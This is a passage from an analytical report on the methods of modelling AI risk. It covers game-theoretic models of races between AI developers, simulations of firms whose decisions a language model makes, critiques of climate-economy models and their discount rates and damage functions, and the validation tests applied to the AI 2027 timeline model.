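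*GATE* produces yearly figures, such as growth, investment and the share of tasks that AI performs. None of its modules represents accidents, misuse or loss of control, so it doesn't estimate risk by itself. A risk modeller could still use it to replace a guessed trend in capability with one that follows from stated assumptions about investment. But the model has a single planner, so it leaves out rivalry, which many people think is what makes AI development dangerous.

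### Races between developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early mathematical model of an AI race in 2016. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, class it as a static game, in which developers decide once how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of finishing first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, made the race a repeated game and added a population of developers who copy strategies that seem to work. Their model is close to an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow individual rules and their interactions produce the overall result.

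Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round they share a benefit b from their current products, and whoever first completes W development steps wins a much larger prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c per round and advances one step. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and advances s steps (s > 1), but is caught with probability q and then earns nothing that round. The developer in the left-hand column earns the following in each round.

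| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | −c + b/2 | −c + (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − q²)b/2 |

The model then adds each developer's share of the prize, spread over the number of rounds that the race lasts. A developer who always plays unsafe also has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all of its earnings, so the model multiplies that developer's total by 1 − p. In one of the examples, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5, q is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The average payoffs per round are then:

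| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| **Always unsafe** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Each developer does better by playing unsafe, whatever the rival does, yet both would earn more if both played safe.

Behaviour spreads by imitation. A developer with average payoff f₁ compares itself with another whose payoff is f₂, and copies the other's strategy with probability

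1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁)))

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. In the example β is 0.1. If 99 developers out of 100 play safe, one of them who looks at the single unsafe developer will copy it with a probability of about 73 percent. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. A third strategy starts safe and then repeats the rival's last move, but where the prize is large and near, it doesn't change the overall result.

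In that situation the per-round earnings hardly matter, and the algebra is short. Two safe developers each average B/2W, while two unsafe ones each average (1 − p)sB/2W. Mutual safety therefore pays more when

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation favours safety when the safe strategy earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers become safe without regulation. Han and colleagues recommend regulation between the thresholds, where developers drift towards unsafe behaviour although they would all be better off safe. Below 0.33, developers earn more by taking the risk, and regulation would reduce their payoffs. The range in which regulation is recommended grows with more than two developers. If the prize is very distant, safe strategies usually win without regulation,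 and Han and colleagues suggest that policymakers may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking.

The model takes the probability of a setback, p, as an input, so it can produce thresholds for p but cannot estimate it. The lower threshold depends on two debatable choices. First, "welfare" means the developers' average payoff, so harm to anyone outside the race doesn't count. Second, the model averages payoffs over rounds, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast is worth 1.5 times as much. If it used the total payoff from a single race instead, mutual safety would be better for the developers at any positive p, and the range of p that warrants regulation would run from 0 to 0.67.

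Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places developers with unequal influence in a network. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race.

### Does a bigger catastrophe slow the race?

Race models disagree about this. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading AI system gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They look for equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning, and concentrate on strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. If the risk is low, racing is an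 equilibrium and holding back is not. If it is high, the reverse is true, and in between either can happen. Starting level with safety, both firms earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective annual rate of disaster, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 30 percent a year and safety advances at half speed, λ must exceed 15 percent a year.

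In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds instead that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter firms from deploying first. In a simplified version of the argument, deploying first is worth V, and deployment leads with probability p to a catastrophe in which every firm loses D. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, a firm gets V − pD by deploying first and −pD by waiting, so deploying first is better by V however large D is.

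The two models differ mainly on whether one firm's restraint lowers the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because a rival that also fears disaster may hold back too. Tan's model assumes the rival will accelerate regardless. The mathematics can't show which assumption fits real developers, and the two imply different policies. Better evidence of danger might be enough to slow the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while in Tan's a government would have to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability or making the winner share the prize.

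### Firms run by a language model

These models represent a company with a few lines of algebra. Some modellers now use a language model to make each actor's decisions instead. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, used this method to study whether insurance against AI failures would make companies more willing to adopt AI.

The simulation covered 300 firms over 300 days, with four AI vendors, four private insurers and an insurer of last resort. At each decision, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, received a description of a firm's finances, experience and neighbours, and returned a choice with a score. These decisions were whether to adopt AI, renew a contract, buy insurance or stop using AI. The model also bargained over prices. Separately, an AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and updating records, and fixed formulas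 converted its failures into financial losses for the simulation.

The team ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, using the same underlying task failures. It also ran the insured market with fixed decision rules in place of the language model.

| Average of three runs | Language model, no insurance | Language model, insurance | Fixed rules, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
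| Firms using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Firms insured at the end | none | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies among 300 firms | 4.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 |

The output is a difference, here about nine percentage points in adoption and three bankruptcies. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which presents a much larger simulator of the same type, describes such comparisons as contrasts within the simulation, under the model's assumptions.

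In the insurance study, some of those assumptions favour the result. A firm adopts AI only if the language model's score clears a threshold that the simulator calculates. The availability of insurance lowers this threshold directly, and it also gives more weight to neighbouring firms' use of AI. Suppose that half of a firm's neighbours use AI, that 80 percent of them are insured where insurance exists, and that there have been no recent claims. Around the middle of the simulation, the required score is then about 0.04 lower with insurance than without it, on a scale where thresholds range from 0.55 to 0.935. The comparison cannot separate this built-in advantage from the language model's own choices.

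Replacing the language model with fixed rules lowered adoption by almost as much as removing insurance did, and left slightly more bankruptcies. The benefits of insurance in this market therefore depend heavily on what makes the decisions, so it matters whether Qwen3-8B chooses as a real company would.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the simulated firms behaved plausibly, but some of the tests only verified that the program worked and did not validate the model. One confirmed that firms saw only three of the four vendors at a time, which the code guarantees. Other tests were more informative, such as one that checked whether digital firms adopt AI earlier, as would be expected from official statistics. The team also acknowledges that, in the model, insurers pay valid claims promptly and without dispute, insured firms never become careless, and no fault hits all of a vendor's customers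 at once. Such a fault is probably the most serious risk for an insurer of AI.

### Do such agents behave like people?

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations that used language models to represent people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking judges, sometimes other language models, whether the behaviour looked believable. None included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary, and most reported a single run. The insurance study does better on both counts, with three paired runs and fourteen further checks with altered settings.

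A traditional agent-based model can be useful because it matches data closely or because it is simple enough that anyone can see why the result emerges. More fundamentally, Larooij and Törnberg doubt that simulations with language models yet do either. Modellers rarely match these simulations to data on the behaviour that matters, and nobody can fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer. The language model's training data may also include accounts of the events or theories in question, in which case the simulation may repeat them instead of producing them independently.

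The evidence since then is mixed. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites large replication studies in which simulated people responded to experimental treatments much as real people had. It also cites studies in which language models got effect sizes wrong, missed differences between groups and drifted from their assigned personalities.

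*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It put nine language models in the same positions as hundreds of people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in an earlier experiment. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Levels of cooperation differed greatly between the nine models, so a modeller who just picks one is making a large assumption. The closest match reproduced the early fall in human cooperation and its later levelling off, but it was chosen from the nine because it best matched the overall human data.

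Individual behaviour matched less well. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The simulated players averaged 29 percent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. If both distributions were roughly normal, about 6 percent of the people would cooperate in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 0.3 percent of the simulated players. The gap was much smaller on a less regular network. Making a fifth of the players act at random improved the fit in some respects, but the simulated players still responded to their neighbours differently from people. More capable language models won't necessarily fix this, because developers train them mainly to be helpful assistants, not to imitate the full variety of human behaviour.

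The lack of variety is a particular problem for risk models, because a single reckless developer or unusually determined attacker may cause most of the harm. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that its simulated people's responses varied 20 to 300 times less than real people's, although the main experimental effects matched well. It recommends including human participants in any study that depends on extreme responses.

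## What critics found in climate-economy models

Epoch AI's *GATE* is an integrated assessment model, a type of model that governments have used for decades. Economists built the first ones for climate change around 1990, and American regulators later relied on them to put a price on carbon emissions. Nobody can check the climate models' most important outputs, such as the damage from warming over the next century, against what happens, because most of that damage lies in the future. The long argument over these models is therefore probably the best precedent for judging a model of AI risk.

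### Two kinds of model

*Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of climate-economy model. Detailed process models represent energy systems and land use, often technology by technology. Analysts typically use them to find the cheapest way of keeping warming below a limit such as 2°C, and most of these models leave out the damage that warming does to the economy. Benefit-cost models are much smaller. They put a monetary value on all the effects of warming and search for the point at which cutting one more ton of emissions would cost as much as the damage it prevents.

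Regulators mainly want the second kind of model to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. *Integrated assessment of climate change* (Weyant, 2014) cites a survey that found 27 independent estimates from 1980 to 2012. Nineteen came from versions of just three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE.

The economist William Nordhaus published the first version of DICE in 1992. It starts from a standard theory of economic growth, in which society gives up some consumption now and invests in capital that allows more consumption later. Nordhaus added emission cuts as another such investment. In the model, economic output causes emissions, emissions build up in the atmosphere and raise the temperature, and warming reduces output. Most of the dispute concerns how warming affects output and how much weight to give losses in the distant future.

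### The damage function

A damage function converts warming into lost output. The 2008 version of DICE used

output = output without warming / (1 + aT + bT²)

where T is the rise in temperature in °C, and a and b are parameters that the modeller chooses. If a is zero, the loss rises roughly with the square of the warming, so doubling the warming almost quadruples a small loss.

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, objects that no economic theory implies the shape of the damage function and that no data exist to estimate its parameters. Modellers usually choose values that give a loss of 1 or 2 percent of output at 2°C and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4°C, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gave losses of 1 to 5 percent for 4°C. But according to Pindyck, the IPCC had taken those figures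 from a survey of integrated assessment models.

Damage functions that agree at moderate warming can give very different losses at severe warming. The three functions below all give a loss of 2 percent at 3°C and differ only in the exponent on temperature. DICE uses the square, Pindyck offers the cube as an equally arbitrary alternative, and the sixth power is an extreme case.

| Power of T | Loss at 2°C | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 4°C | Loss at 6°C |
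|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 10.3% | 56.6% |

Economists would have to detect a difference of 0.3 percent of world output to tell the first two functions apart at 2°C, and ordinary booms and recessions would easily hide a difference that small. The functions give very different results at 6°C, but nobody has observed an economy at that level of warming.

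The damage function may also reduce the wrong quantity. DICE lowers the level of output in a warm year, whereas Pindyck expects warming to slow growth, partly because adapting to it uses up money that would otherwise go into research and new capital. He cites studies of more than a hundred countries that found such an effect. Small reductions in growth compound, so a fall from 2 to 1.9 percent a year for a century would leave final output about 9 percent lower.

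### One loss at two discount rates

Much of the damage from today's emissions will come many decades from now. To compare it with the cost of cutting emissions today, modellers apply a discount rate, usually

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. To someone who consumes twice as much, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

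The economist Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government in 2007, set δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η at 1. Nordhaus tried to match market data in 2008 and set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2. If consumption per person grows by 1.4 percent a year, Stern's values give a discount rate of 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's give 4.3 percent. A loss of $1 million a century from now is then worth

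$1 million / 1.014^100 ≈ $250,000

today at the lower rate, but only about $15,000 at the higher one. The loss keeps 25 percent of its size in the first case and 1.5 percent in the second, a seventeenfold difference from one contested input. Faster growth widens the gap. Pindyck puts Nordhaus's rate at about 5.5 percent, which implies growth of 2 percent, and at that growth rate the difference is about twenty-ninefold.

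Stern's assumptions implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton, while Nordhaus's implied about $20 or less. The two economists disagreed partly about what people owe to future generations, a question that better climate data would not have settled. A US government interagency group adopted 3 percent as its central discount rate without claiming that it was correct. For a ton emitted in 2020, the group's 2016 estimates were $12 at 5 percent, $42 at 3 percent and $62 at 2.5 percent.

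### A false look of precision

Pindyck (2015) concludes in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that a modeller who favours strict or lenient policy can choose inputs that support that preference, then present a personal opinion as a scientific result. The models' complexity makes this worse, because few readers can follow how the equations interact.

Pindyck cites *The Limits to Growth* as a warning. This report from the early 1970s used system-dynamics models, run on a computer, to argue that the world would soon run short of natural resources. In Pindyck's view, the models left out a basic economic balancing loop. As a resource gets scarcer, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Pindyck thinks the use of a computer made the argument look more scientific than it was.

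Some modellers answer that they can assign probability distributions to the uncertain parameters and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck replies that they don't know the right distributions either. In earlier work he compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid it. He argues that if the equation itself is a guess, simulating it teaches us nothing. That seems too strong, since it would be useful to learn that a policy looked good under every plausible distribution. But a histogram of thousands of runs can easily give the false impression that the simulation has added knowledge that wasn't in its inputs.

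The evidence gives less support to another of Pindyck's claims, that the choice between DICE, PAGE and other models hardly matters once someone has picked a discount rate. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, call the variation between the government's three models "particularly striking", with FUND consistently giving the lowest damages. Weyant's earlier review found that results could differ by up to a factor of ten between models. These differences give little reason to trust the models, however. The interagency group pooled 150,000 runs for each discount rate, weighting all three models equally, without explaining why they disagreed or which was more credible.

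### Understated damages and fat tails

Stern raised a different objection in 2013. According to Pindyck, he argued that the damage functions ignore many possible effects of climate change, some of them catastrophic. Later revisions give this some support. Between 2010 and 2016, the interagency group raised its central estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 from $26 to $42, partly because the modellers had updated their damage functions and added an explicit treatment of sea level rise to DICE and PAGE. Including other missing effects could lower the estimate, because people will adapt to a warmer climate in ways that a damage function may not include.

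Extreme outcomes are harder to handle, because they may dominate the whole calculation. Part of the reason lies in the physics. Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In a simple model by the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker,

S = S₀ / (1 − f)

where S₀ is the warming without any feedback and f is the strength of the feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground. If S₀ is 1.2°C, raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the warming from 2.4 to 3°C. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the warming from 6 to 12°C. Uncertainty about f that looks modest and symmetrical therefore produces a long upper tail for S.

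The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 how such a fat tail could affect a benefit-cost calculation. Suppose that each doubling of warming is one-eighth as likely as the last but does sixteen times as much harm. Each doubling then adds twice as much to the expected harm as the last, so the total grows without limit. A Monte Carlo simulation would still return a finite answer, because it makes a finite number of draws, but the answer would depend on how far into the tail those draws reached.

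Weitzman called his result a "dismal theorem". Metcalf and Stock note that its details depend on the mathematical form of the assumptions, and Pindyck has shown that a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify large spending on emission cuts by itself. In the example, if the harm stops growing at some level of warming, each further doubling adds only an eighth as much as the one before, and the total is finite. The result then depends on how the modeller values a near-total loss, and data on mild warming can't help the modeller choose that value. Even so, people who dislike risk should pay something to insure against the worst cases, and a damage function fitted to warming of 2 or 3°C can't be used to work out how much.

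### Carbon removal in process models

Process models take the temperature limit as given, so they don't need a damage function, but they have a related problem with discounting. Many of their scenarios for limiting warming rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later this century. Climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticised this reliance in 2016 because nobody had shown that removal would work on such a scale.

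A model that minimises discounted cost will tend to favour removing carbon dioxide later over cutting emissions now. Suppose that cutting a ton of emissions now costs $50, while removing a ton in fifty years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the $300 is worth about $26 today, so the model's lowest-cost plan is to emit now and remove later. If the removal technology then fails, the carbon dioxide will already be in the air.

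The criticism is fair if someone reads the scenario as a plan. The scenario may still be a correct answer to a what-if question, and modellers can rerun it with a cap on carbon removal to see how much extra effort is needed early on. But readers can mistake the cheapest path under an optimistic assumption for a finding that the path is feasible.

### Why some economists kept the models

Weyant defends the models by arguing that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in scientific knowledge rather than from how people build the models. This is a good reply to anyone who expects that abandoning the models would remove the uncertainty, but a weaker one to Pindyck, who complains that the models obscure those gaps from the officials who use the results.

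Metcalf and Stock start from what officials need. In 2006 the US agency in charge of fuel-economy standards left the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide out of its calculation for light trucks because it considered the benefit too uncertain to value. A federal court rejected this in 2008 because the value was "certainly not zero". An agency that leaves the value out of a benefit-cost analysis in effect sets it to zero, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong.

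Metcalf and Stock judge ways of setting the social cost of carbon by five criteria. The method should use the best available science and quantify its uncertainty; be transparent and replicable; be regularly updated and reviewed by experts; show where further research would help most; and withstand legal challenges and political influence. By these criteria, they prefer the interagency process to the alternatives, although they want fixed dates for updates and formal outside review. They argue for a well-run procedure, but such a procedure can still produce a wrong estimate. They accept that decisions based on the estimate will have to be made before the uncertainty is resolved.

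### Does expert opinion escape the objection?

Pindyck would replace the models with a short calculation based on expert judgement. Experts would list a few catastrophic outcomes, give each a probability, and estimate the emission cuts needed to prevent them. Dividing the present value of the benefits by the tons of emissions avoided gives a rough social cost of carbon.

In his illustration, the outcomes fifty years from now are a 20 percent chance of losing 10 percent of output, a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent, and a 5 percent chance of losing half. The expected loss is

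0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5%

of output in that year. Discounted at 1.4 percent a year, this is equivalent to 3.7 percent of the same output today, and at 4.3 percent a year it is equivalent to 0.9 percent. The dispute over the discount rate is therefore still there, though smaller, because the horizon is fifty years instead of a hundred. The probabilities are also no better founded than the parameters of a damage function. An expert who raises the chance of the worst outcome from 5 to 10 percent increases the expected loss by a third, and no record exists that could show which figure is right.

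Pindyck admits that this calculation is also a model, and his objection to arbitrary inputs still applies to it. His objection to false precision mostly doesn't, because all the assumptions fit on one page and a critic can change any of them by hand. A technical drawback is that the calculation gives the average benefit per ton over a very large cut in emissions, whereas the social cost of carbon is the damage from one more ton, and the two can differ.

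Metcalf and Stock doubt that an expert panel would be transparent or free of politics, since official panels usually have to represent a range of views. They also argue that it would be absurd to forbid the experts to use integrated assessment models, but Pindyck's 2015 paper explicitly allows experts to base their opinions on such models. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because both sides would use expert judgement and differ on whether to run it through a large model before anyone sees the result.

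### A retracted damage function

Metcalf and Stock were optimistic that new studies would soon base damage functions on real data. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published one of the most prominent attempts in *Nature* in April 2024. It examined how changes in temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. Its headline projection was $38 trillion a year in damage by 2049, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025).

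The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to risk. It adopted the new damage function less than seven months after the paper came out. NGFS (2024) reported that estimated losses from gradual warming had "significantly increased" as a result.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. According to NGFS (2025), the results changed noticeably when the critics removed a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. The study had also probably understated its uncertainty, because it didn't account for the fact that neighbouring regions tend to move together. This second mistake is easy to make and can greatly understate the margin of error. If 1,000 regions move in blocks of ten, they carry about as much information as 100 independent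 regions, and the true margin of error is about three times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

The PIK team corrected the data and the method. NGFS (2024), in a notice later added to its scenarios page, told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results". But *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported that the revised analysis indicated smaller economic losses than the original. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), PIK accepted full responsibility for the error and said the team would submit a new version. It maintained that damages up to mid-century would still exceed the cost of cutting emissions.

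The central banks' network did not immediately replace the affected figures. It told users to bear the retraction in mind, listed the outputs that did not depend on the paper, and promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee. Banks that had already used the higher losses had to work out for themselves which results to redo.

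This episode counts against the hope that data would quickly settle the damage function. But the retracted function was better than the one in DICE in one respect, because it was based on data that critics could re-examine to find the mistake. If Pindyck is right that the DICE function rests on no data, nobody could have caught an error in it this way. Even a corrected version of the retracted function will have to extrapolate from past weather to a much warmer world, and the network acknowledges that the function left out rising seas, tipping points and future adaptation.

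### Six methods and four criteria

Researchers have examined process models more systematically. They use six methods, three of which compare a model with observations. Modellers can run hindcasts, which simulate a past period, or compare old projections with what has happened since. They can also test whether a model reproduces stylised facts, broad historical patterns such as the move from traditional fuels to electricity as poor countries get richer. Two other methods compare models with one another. Intercomparison projects run the same scenario through several models, while a model hierarchy compares a complex model with much simpler models of the same system. The sixth method is sensitivity analysis.

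Specialists in these models have proposed four criteria for judging the results:

- **Appropriateness:** the model suits the question that someone is asking.
- **Interpretability:** users can trace a result back to the model's structure and assumptions.
- **Credibility:** users have good grounds for confidence in the analysis.
- **Relevance:** the results help with decisions that policymakers actually face.

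Critics recommend using several validation methods together because a model can pass one and fail another. Process models projected growth in new technologies broadly in line with the fastest growth seen in the past, but the same kind of model repeatedly underestimated how fast renewable energy would grow. A modeller who had checked only against past growth might have kept growth limits that were already too tight.

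None of the four criteria requires accurate forecasts, and the specialists who proposed them acknowledge that evaluation does not make the models better at predicting the future. This approach is close to Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose and has the same weakness, since users may find a model clear, relevant and credible when it is wrong. The specialists also limited their proposal to process models. Benefit-cost models are usually simple enough for outsiders to follow, so the debate about them is mostly over whether their assumptions are defensible.

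### From DICE to GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* model has several similar faults, starting with the discount rate. Users can set both pure time preference and the planner's aversion to risk, which correspond to δ and η. In DICE, these values affect which climate policy looks best, but in *GATE* they also affect the forecast, because a more patient planner invests more in AI and automation arrives sooner. Someone who adopts Stern's ethical view of future generations would therefore get an earlier date for automation, although real investors' behaviour hasn't changed. The model calculates what an ideal planner would do, which a reader can easily mistake for what companies will do.

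The closest equivalent to a damage function is the curve that relates computing power to the share of tasks AI can perform. Two of its parameters are the computing power needed for full automation, which Epoch AI describes as highly uncertain, and the size of the gap between early and full automation. As with warming of 6°C, the most important part of the curve is outside the range anyone has observed, and different curves could give similar results for current AI systems but very different results for later ones.

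*GATE* omits research outside AI partly for mathematical reasons. If AI could speed up that research, many parameter values would produce runaway growth and unlimited future consumption, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle. Epoch AI says the omission may make the model's estimates of economic impact too low. Weitzman's tail caused a similar problem, and in both cases an assumption that keeps the sums finite may also exclude the outcomes that matter most.

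*GATE*'s optional treatment of uncertainty assigns probabilities to several possible curves, and Pindyck would ask where those probabilities come from. *GATE* also offers ready-made sets of parameters, such as values at the 95th percentile of published estimates. A user could mistake the result for a one-in-twenty case, but the chance that even two independent parameters are both at or above their 95th percentiles is one in 400.

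Discounting matters much less for some other AI risk models. SaferAI's cyber models look only a year ahead, so raising the discount rate from 1.4 to 4.3 percent would lower the present value of a loss by only about 3 percent. Their main weakness is more like that of the damage function in climate-economy models, because they depend on experts' guesses about what attackers could do with an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

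Unlike AI risk models, climate-economy models are partly based on physics. *On the Physics of Three Integrated Assessment Models* (Calel and Stainforth, 2017) separates the physical assumptions of such models from the economic ones, so that readers can see which kind makes the results differ. Reviewers can then check the physical part against measured temperatures and established laws. Research can also reduce the uncertainty in that part, though perhaps slowly. Pindyck thought in 2013 that the strength of the key feedbacks might be unknowable for the foreseeable future, but in 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

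*GATE* is based on measurements of chips and spending, but there is no comparable science of how computing power turns into the ability to do a job. Epoch AI says researchers still poorly understand how efficiency gains relate to breakthroughs that open up new capabilities. The least certain step in a model of AI automation comes near the beginning, so every later figure depends on it, whereas in a climate-economy model it comes near the end, after the physics.

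AI changes quickly, so modellers can check a forecast of automation over the next three years long before climate modellers can check a forecast of damage in 2100. Epoch AI suggests that a future version of its model with real markets could be tested even earlier, because wages and interest rates would reflect what people expect, but the current version produces no prices. The speed of change also means that the relationships in a model may shift before anyone has measured them. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way whatever governments decide, whereas AI developers change what they build in response to new laws, new prices and one another.

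## Testing a model's logic and code

Reviewers can find some of a model's faults without outcome data. For example, an equation may contradict something they know about the system, a formula may give absurd answers for unusual inputs, or the program may not calculate what its author intended.

### Structure before behaviour

Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, and Peter Senge published the standard list of such tests in 1980. It had 17 entries, which John Sterman cut to 12 in his 2000 textbook. In *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Zagonel and Corbet (2006) regrouped the tests by the kind of modelling they suit. A leading modeller had told them the original list was so daunting that many people might never have used any of it.

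Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, puts the tests in a fixed order. Modellers first compare each equation with what they know about the real system, without running a simulation. They then run the model under unusual conditions that might expose a fault in its structure. They compare its output with historical patterns only if it passes both tests. A model can match history by accident, so it fails if a critic shows that one of its equations contradicts a known causal relationship, however well its output fits.

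| Test | Question for the modeller | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent units | Do both sides of each equation have the same units, without a made-up conversion factor? | Attacks per year multiplied by a benchmark score do not give dollars per year. |
| Extreme conditions | Is the result still plausible when an input is zero or enormous? | With no attackers, expected losses from attacks should be zero. |
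| Boundary adequacy | Does the model include everything that would change the answer? | A ten-year model of cybercrime needs defenders who respond to attacks. |
| Real-world parameters | Does each parameter stand for something in the world? | The share of phishing emails that get a reply does, but a "danger multiplier" does not. |
| Right behaviour for the right reason | Do the causes in the model match the real ones? | A model that explains rising losses by more attacks fails if the real cause is larger ransoms. |

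Sterman added a test of the arithmetic: the modeller shortens the simulation's time step and checks that the results barely move.

Checks of structure, units and boundaries take little effort. Zagonel and Corbet cite a 2005 comparison in which they gave more benefit for the effort than sensitivity analysis did, though the measures were partly subjective. But a model can also pass a check that could not have found a fault in it. The AI Safety Camp model of pausing AI puts every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, so a units check can never find a mismatch. Barlas considers passing a units check meaningful only if the equations contain no scaling factors that lack a real-world meaning, and a model that converts grievance into regulation can hardly avoid such factors.

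### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The best-documented case of such testing in AI involves a forecasting model published with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published both. The model forecasts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A risk modeller could use that date as an input, though it is not itself a risk estimate. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's equations and code.

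The simpler of the model's two methods starts from measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 80 percent success. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and chose a horizon at which a system would count as a superhuman coder. They then shortened the predicted time to reach that horizon to account for AI speeding up AI research. In 45 percent of runs, growth before that adjustment was superexponential, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. Most other runs used exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long.

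Leaving the research speed-up aside, n superexponential doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n − 1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the first ten doublings take 29 months, the next ten take 10 months, and the ten after that take less than 4. The total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at 45 months, and the formula returns a complex number for any later date. This limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent reduction, so changing the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder does not affect it.

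A Reddit user ran what was in effect an extreme-conditions test by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date still came out as mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The new starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter, so reaching the same threshold takes about 36 extra doublings, which would add more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. One of the forecasters set the threshold at about six weeks of human work, roughly ten doublings above 15 minutes. On the superexponential curve, the wait to reach it grows only from 29 months to just under 45.

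Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, answer that the test lowered the starting point without also lengthening the first doubling. They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker starting system should come with a much longer first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. With a starting point of 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years and the whole series more than 160 years.

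This answers the nanosecond test well. It also means that the program lets users set two inputs separately even though the theory links them, so changing only one gives nonsense. The 45-month limit still applies to the inputs the forecasters used, so the forecast still depends on whether there is good reason to expect this curve.

### Reasons for the curve

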